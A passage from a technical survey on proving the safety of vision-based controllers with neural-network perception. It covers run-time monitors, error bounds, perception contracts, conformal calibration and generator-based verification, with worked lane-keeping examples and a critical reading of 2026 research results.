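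The survey did not count how often researchers test their assumptions, but it recommends that they state the sensing conditions their guarantees need and show how the results change when those conditions get worse. One paper it cites states such a condition precisely, requiring that at most k measurements be missing in every window of m. For the car that crashes after three consecutive misses, allowing at most two misses in any three frames would be enough to prevent the crash. Unlike an average miss rate, this condition directly limits how long errors can persist.

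### Can a monitor react in time?

A run-time monitor could check the assumptions during operation and switch to a safe fallback when one fails. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check whether the machine is within its intended operating conditions, monitors that look for images unlike the training data, and monitors that look for signs that the network's answer is wrong. Unfamiliar images are only a rough proxy for errors, because a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. Persistent errors can be especially hard to spot. Some monitors look for objects that suddenly disappear or change class, so they won't flag an object that the detector has missed from the start.

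Statistical evidence of a shift takes time to accumulate. Suppose a detector's miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, and a monitor somehow learns immediately whether each report was right. If the monitor may raise only one false alarm per 100,000 frames on average, a standard approximation for the average delay with independent misses is

ln(100,000) / [0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9)] ≈ 260 frames.

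That is almost nine seconds at 30 frames per second. By then, there is about an 80% chance that a car that crashes after three consecutive misses has already crashed. Real monitors rarely have access to the correct answer, so they may need even longer.

A model of the cause can shorten the delay. In the visibility example, missing a known obstacle in a single frame raises the probability of an obscured view from 10% to 82%. A second miss raises it to 99.5%, with one frame left before the crash. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) use models of this type, in which a hidden state produces the observations. Their monitor considers every transition probability within a learned range and reports the highest resulting risk. They prove that it never reports less risk than an ideal monitor, provided that the true system lies within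 the model. If the environment changes so much that this is no longer true, both the monitor and the controller lose their guarantees.

The best experimental results from 2026 are for warnings of danger, which are easier to score than violations of an assumption. In simulated driving, *EvoEye* (2026) detected all 25 safety violations in one setting and 98 of 99 in another, with median warnings of 4.2 and 2.8 seconds respectively. A simpler monitor based on the time to collision detected every violation but gave only 1.1 seconds' warning. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle needs at least 1.25 seconds' warning to stop in time if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, plus any reaction time.

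Off-road driving was harder. *CUSP* (2026) detected 85 of 142 hazardous events at five sites, compared with 26 for each of the two best alternatives, while raising up to about ten alarms an hour. *CUSP*'s alarm came more than two seconds before an intervention in 64 events (45%), but within three seconds of the start of the hazard in only 22% of events.

Some alarms come too late to prevent a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compared monitors for robots controlled by neural networks. In three of four settings, a strong existing monitor raised its alarms, on average, after the failure had begun. The paper's own method was consistently timely, although a language model had supplied the failure start times. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tested warning scores under changed visual conditions but did not use them to trigger a fallback,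 so its results do not show that a warning would have prevented a failure.

To include a monitor in a guarantee, engineers need to know how often it reacts in time. Let r be the probability that an assumption fails during a run, and d the probability that the monitor catches this early enough for a safe fallback to take over. If every uncaught case counts as a failure of the system, then

failure probability ≤ failure probability while the assumptions hold + r × (1 − d).

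*CUSP* gave more than two seconds' warning for 45% of events. If d were also 45%, the last term alone would exceed a limit of 0.001 once the assumptions failed in more than 0.18% of runs. The value of d also depends on which disturbances the engineers used to test the monitor. A monitor tested on fog and darkness may react much more slowly to a kind of glare that the tests did not include. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that calibrating an alarm threshold on data does not make it a formal guarantee.

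## Can a bound on the perception error replace an error rate?

A safety proof can use a maximum error instead of an error rate. If every estimate lies within a stated distance of the truth, the proof needs no probabilities for how often errors occur or whether they persist. However, it is difficult to show that a neural network stays within the bound on every image. Researchers usually test this on a sample of images, which gives another error rate, the fraction of estimates that exceed the bound.

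### A car that keeps its lane

Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, positive to the right. The network reports x + e, where e is the perception error. At each step the controller steers back by a fraction k of the reported distance, while wind or an uneven road pushes the car sideways by w:

x′ = x − k(x + e) + w, with |e| ≤ E, |w| ≤ W and 0 < k ≤ 1.

Rearranging gives x′ = (1 − k)x − ke + w. If the car is within r metres of the centre, its next position satisfies

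|x′| ≤ (1 − k)r + kE + W,

and the right-hand side is at most r exactly when r ≥ E + W/k. Once the car is within E + W/k of the centre, it therefore never leaves that interval.

Suppose k = 0.5, W = 0.1 m, and the car must stay within 0.8 m of the centre. The interval then has a radius of E + 0.2 m, so the proof needs E ≤ 0.6 m.

| Largest perception error E | Radius of the interval | Guarantee |
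|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 1.1 m | None |
| 0.55 m | 0.75 m | Safe, with 0.05 m to spare |
| 0.3 m | 0.5 m | Safe, with 0.3 m to spare |

Cutting the largest error from 0.9 to 0.55 metres creates the guarantee. A further cut to 0.3 metres only adds margin, so the system could tolerate sideways pushes of up to 0.25 metres instead of 0.1.

With E = 0.9, the car can leave the safe area. If every estimate is 0.9 metres too far left and the wind always pushes right, a car that starts in the centre is 0.55 metres right of it after one step and 0.825 metres after two. This shows that a constant error is the worst case, so the proof already covers the persistent errors that cause problems for Markov chains.

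The calculation uses the network's maximum error, not its average. A network that is always off by 0.55 metres gets a guarantee, but one that is usually off by 0.1 metres and occasionally by 0.9 does not. Halving the second network's average error would probably keep the car nearer the centre on most journeys, but the network would still get no guarantee if its maximum error stayed the same.

Changing the controller helps only a little. Setting k = 1 reduces the radius to E + 0.1, so the car can tolerate errors of up to 0.7 metres. No permitted value of k makes a larger error bound sufficient.

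### The two conditions of a perception contract

A single bound E treats every position alike, although both the network's errors and their consequences vary with position. A perception contract instead gives each true state x its own set M(x) of allowed estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment within a stated range, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
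- **Correctness:** the closed loop meets its safety requirement whenever every estimate lies in M(x).

If both conditions hold and the stated range includes every state the system can reach, the system is safe. In the lane example, M(x) could contain all estimates within 0.6 metres of x, and the calculation above proves correctness. Engineers can often prove correctness because it involves only the controller, the dynamics and M. Conformance also involves the camera and the network, so they usually only test it.

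The approach goes back to *Verifying Controllers with Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, a 2022 study of vision-based lane keeping by Hsieh and colleagues. They built M from data and proved correctness with program analysis, but checked conformance only on examples.

Li and colleagues applied contracts to two harder tasks, landing an aircraft from 2,300 metres away and flying a drone through a series of gates. Their algorithm narrows the range of states and environments until it finds either a contract that proves the requirement or an environment in which the system fails. The conditions it flagged as potentially unsafe included a low sun. The algorithm is certain to finish only if the contracts converge on the network's actual output as the range of environments shrinks. Li and colleagues checked this convergence empirically.

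To measure conformance, they run the network on n samples and find the share p̂ of estimates that lie within the contract. With confidence 1 − δ, the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

About 23,000 samples are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that the true share is at most one percentage point below the measured share. The formula requires the contract to be chosen before the samples are drawn, but the published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so a rigorous test would need new ones.

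Even a contract that holds for 99% of samples does not make the system 99% safe, because the risk of a violation adds up over a run and may be highest in the most dangerous states. Păsăreanu and colleagues similarly object that, with earlier models of perception, the probability that the model describes the network correctly does not give a probability that the whole system is safe.

### Correcting estimates during operation

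A contract says which estimates are allowed in a given true state, but a moving car knows only the estimate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse. For a report y, they calculate

M⁻¹(y) = all true states x for which y is an allowed estimate.

The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of those states. For example, if the network reports a gap of 20 metres to the vehicle ahead and the true gap could be from 15 to 25 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 15 metres.

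Miao and colleagues prove that this correction keeps the car safe if the network conforms to the contract, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The last condition holds for following distance, because braking that is hard enough at 15 metres is also hard enough at 25. It can fail for position in the lane, because steering sharply left keeps a car at the right edge in the lane but takes a car at the left edge out of it. Ranking positions by their distance from the centre is therefore unsafe when the network cannot determine which side the car is on.

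The method was tested on a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps its lane. Three road layouts, six weather conditions and three controllers gave 54 cases, all of which were safe with perfect perception. With the actual networks, only the nine clear-weather cases were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 cases safe and kept all nine clear-weather cases safe. The 33 journeys took an average of 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe simply by stopping.

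In the logs of the remaining 12 cases, the true state fell outside the calculated set, which violates conformance. Miao and colleagues had trained a second network on 5,000 examples to produce this set of possible states for each report, instead of deriving it from a verified contract. On new data, the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time.

This explains why the theorem's guarantee did not apply to those 12 runs, but probably not why they failed while others succeeded. If violations occurred independently in 8.8% of observations, a run with 50 observations would have a 1% chance of containing none, so many of the 33 successful runs probably contained violations too. The choice of controller seems to have mattered, because all three controllers used the same perception and correction method, yet nine of the failures occurred with one, three with another and none with the third.

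*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* also calculates a set of likely true states from each perception output, but it trains a controller that provably handles the uncertainty in that set. This guarantee also holds only if the true state is in the set.

### Deriving the requirement from the system

Engineers can also start with the controller and the dynamics and work out how accurate perception needs to be. In the lane example, the next position is 0.5(x − e) + w. It stays within 0.8 metres for every permitted push exactly when |x − e| ≤ 1.4, so the reported position must lie between 2x − 1.4 and 2x + 1.4.

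| True position | Allowed reports | Largest error to the left | Largest error to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | −1.4 to 1.4 m | 1.4 m | 1.4 m |
| 0.4 m right | −0.6 to 2.2 m | 1.0 m | 1.8 m |
| 0.8 m right | 0.2 to 3.0 m | 0.6 m | 2.2 m |

This is the weakest requirement that keeps the car safe with this controller, because a network that breaks it can let the car leave the safe area on the next step. It is much easier to meet than an error limit of 0.6 metres everywhere. For example, errors of 0.9 metres are harmless within half a metre of the centre, as long as errors elsewhere stay below 0.6 metres.

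In their paper on assumption generation, Păsăreanu and colleagues automate this derivation for the taxiing aircraft. Their program has three main steps:

1. It combines the controller and dynamics into one model in which the network may report anything.
2. It marks every state in which the aircraft breaks a safety limit, then works backwards to find the estimates that make such a failure unavoidable.
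3. It forbids those estimates and allows all others.

The result is a list of acceptable estimates for each true state. With three positions and three headings, there are nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is centred and heading straight, all nine are acceptable, because it can recover from any single wrong turn. When it is on the right and heading straight, six are acceptable. When it is on the right and heading right, only the three estimates that make the controller turn left are acceptable.

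A network that always met these requirements would make the modelled aircraft completely safe, even if many of its estimates were wrong. TaxiNet does not meet them. When the aircraft is on the right and heading right, TaxiNet gives an acceptable estimate in 74% of cases but gets both position and heading correct in only 31%, according to the error rates in the paper's appendix. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the requirements as targets for training and testing, since they are less strict than requiring every estimate to be correct.

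The derivation requires no images and scales reasonably well, taking 82 seconds on a laptop for a version with 303 possible estimates. Li and colleagues instead build their contracts from the network's measured behaviour, so the contracts describe what a particular network can do as well as what the system requires.

The run-time monitor described earlier enforces a version of the requirement that refers only to estimates, because an aircraft in operation does not know its true state. The monitor works in the model because the starting state is known and every action has exactly one outcome, so it can work out the true state from the sequence of actions, without a camera. This may not carry over to a real taxiway, where small disturbances would add up until the calculation was useless. A monitor that allowed for them would have to stop the aircraft whenever any of its possible positions was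 in danger. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that in some systems no requirement on the estimates alone can ensure safety.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

A *control barrier function* assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe area and zero at its edge. In the lane example, h(x) = 0.8 − |x| is one such function. A filter between the controller and the steering permits only actions that keep h from falling too fast, so h never becomes negative.

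An ordinary control barrier function assumes that the filter receives the true state. Dean and colleagues developed *measurement-robust* control barrier functions, which add a margin for perception error. An action must satisfy the safety condition for every state within the error bound of the estimate, not just for the estimate itself.

Suppose the filter can choose any sideways correction u, so that x′ = x + u + w. If the true position may be up to E from the estimate x̂, the next position can differ from x̂ + u by up to E + 0.1. For an estimate near the centre, the filter must therefore choose u within 0.7 − E of −x̂. With E = 0.55 metres, u can vary by 0.15 metres on either side of −x̂, and with E = 0.2 metres it can vary by 0.5 metres. The filter can keep the car safe under either bound, but the smaller one gives the controller more room for other goals, such as a smooth ride. With E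 above 0.7 metres, no correction is safe for every possible position.

The system is guaranteed to stay in the safe area only if the error bound is never exceeded, the model of the dynamics is accurate, and the filter always has at least one permitted action. Barrier functions can use a bound on the perception error, but the bound must be obtained by another method.

### Getting the bound from data

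*Conformal prediction* can supply such a bound with a stated probability. Engineers run the network on n calibration images with known positions and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For an allowed failure rate of α, they set E to the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and α = 1%, this is the 990th smallest error. The error on the next image is then at most E with probability at least 99%, whatever the error distribution.

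The condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the new image could equally well have appeared anywhere among the calibration images. Distribution shift violates it, and the control loop can too, because the steering determines which images the camera takes next. The 99% is also only an average over all images.

The guarantee is for one image, so the risk again adds up over a run. To keep the probability of exceeding the bound during thirty steps to at most 0.1%, engineers need α = 1/30,000, which requires at least 29,999 calibration images. If they use exactly 29,999, E is the largest error among them.

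An earlier section said that establishing the same error rate at 95% confidence takes 90,000 error-free images. Conformal prediction needs fewer images because its probability also averages over the random draw of the calibration set. With 29,999 independent calibration images, there is a 37% chance that the true rate of errors above E is higher than 1 in 30,000.

Calibrating on whole runs avoids adding up risks. Engineers record the largest error in each of 999 runs and use the 990th smallest of these values as E. All the errors in a new run then stay within E with probability at least 99%, even if errors persist within a run. The new run must be exchangeable with the old ones, so a new controller generally requires new calibration runs.

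Engineers can also use conformal prediction to calibrate an alarm. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, trained a detector to recognise images from which a simulated taxiing aircraft would later leave the runway. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee on the detector's recall, the share of such images it catches. When the detector raises an alarm, a fallback controller takes over. The detector identified system failures better than methods based on the network's prediction error or uncertainty.

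The recall guarantee covers only the detector, so the aircraft's safety also depends on whether the fallback controller can still rescue it. The earlier study by Chakraborty and Bansal showed that this may be impossible near the edge of the runway, even with perfect perception.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Some other methods, including the braking-car proof from the first section, keep the network in the proof and replace the camera with an image generator. The generator g(s, z) makes an image from the true state s and a list of random numbers z, which represents lighting, road texture and other variation. In 2022, Katz and colleagues used such a generator to verify image-based controllers.

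Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, require that, for every state and every real environment, some z gives a generated image within a distance ε of the real one. The verifier then covers all values of z and every image within ε of each generated image. For a given starting state, it calculates all the states the system could reach within K steps. If none is unsafe, the real system is also safe from that start for K steps.

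This result holds for the worst case over the environment, so it covers persistent errors. The controller's robustness also directly affects the proof. Suppose the best generated match for a 128-pixel image has a mean squared error of 0.01 per pixel. The two images are then about 1.1 apart in Euclidean distance, and the verifier has to allow for any change of that size. If the controller's steering varies little between similar images, the set of reachable states is smaller.

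The evidence for ε is weak. Ma and colleagues searched for the best z for each image in a test set and reported the average error, which fell rapidly as they gave the generator more random numbers. Their search may have missed better matches, so the average may overstate the error. But the theorem needs a limit on the largest error over all states and environments, which a small average does not provide.

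Near the edges of the safe area, each proof also relies on the generator to produce realistic images of positions it was not trained on. In the driving simulator, the training data covered positions up to 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane, while the safety limit was 1 metre. For the aircraft, the figures were 10 and 12.5 metres.

### Training for the safety of the whole system

Ma and colleagues go further and train the controller so that the proof succeeds. Their controller turns an image directly into an action, so it has no separate perception classifier whose accuracy they could measure. The method appeared as a preprint in 2025 and at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2026.

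Training starts with a controller that already performs well and minimises a weighted sum of two quantities. The first is an ordinary performance loss, such as how far the controller's actions differ from known good ones, and the second is how far the verified range of states spreads over K steps. For lane following, the spread is based on the largest possible distances from the centre line. Because the verifier's bounds change smoothly with the controller's parameters, the training program can calculate which parameter changes would shrink the bounds.

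To make this practical, the program also trains more often on starting states from which safety is hard to prove, and it gradually extends the horizon K from a short initial value.

Verifying every possible starting state would be too slow, so the final guarantee is *semi-probabilistic*. It covers all the environments the generator can represent, but only a sample of N starting states. If the verifier proves V of them safe, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new start is safe for K steps is at least

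V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

The experiments used N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, which makes the second term 3.0 percentage points. The formula therefore could not guarantee more than 97.0% for any controller, even if the verifier proved all 2,000 starts safe. In that case, the rule of three would support a guarantee of about 99.85% at the same confidence.

The researchers compared their method with three others on a simulated taxiing aircraft, car and drone, and on a small physical race car. They plotted the guaranteed safety probability against the horizon K and reported that their method gave significantly higher guarantees than any of the others.

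Safety alone can be a misleading measure of success. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), which is not specific to vision, found that two existing training methods produced drones with long safety guarantees mainly because the drones had learned to stay in place. One of those methods, RESPO, is also one of the three that Ma and colleagues compared.

They therefore also measured ordinary performance, in 100 runs of 200 steps from random starting states. For lane following, the controller earned up to one point per step, depending on how close the vehicle stayed to the centre line. The new controllers performed well in all four settings, and on the drone task they scored much higher than the alternatives. Another of the three methods, VSRL, could not be trained on the drone task because it tries to verify the controller for every possible image, including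 those no camera would take.

The result depends on which generator replaces the camera. In the aircraft task, controllers trained with one type of generator had better safety guarantees and higher scores than controllers trained with another. A better guarantee does not necessarily mean a safer aircraft, because a generator that produces less varied images also leaves fewer cases for the verifier to rule out.

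Image size remains a severe restriction. The aircraft and car experiments used greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels, and the drone experiment used 64 × 64. A TaxiNet image contains almost 1,700 times as many pixel values as an 8 × 16 greyscale image.
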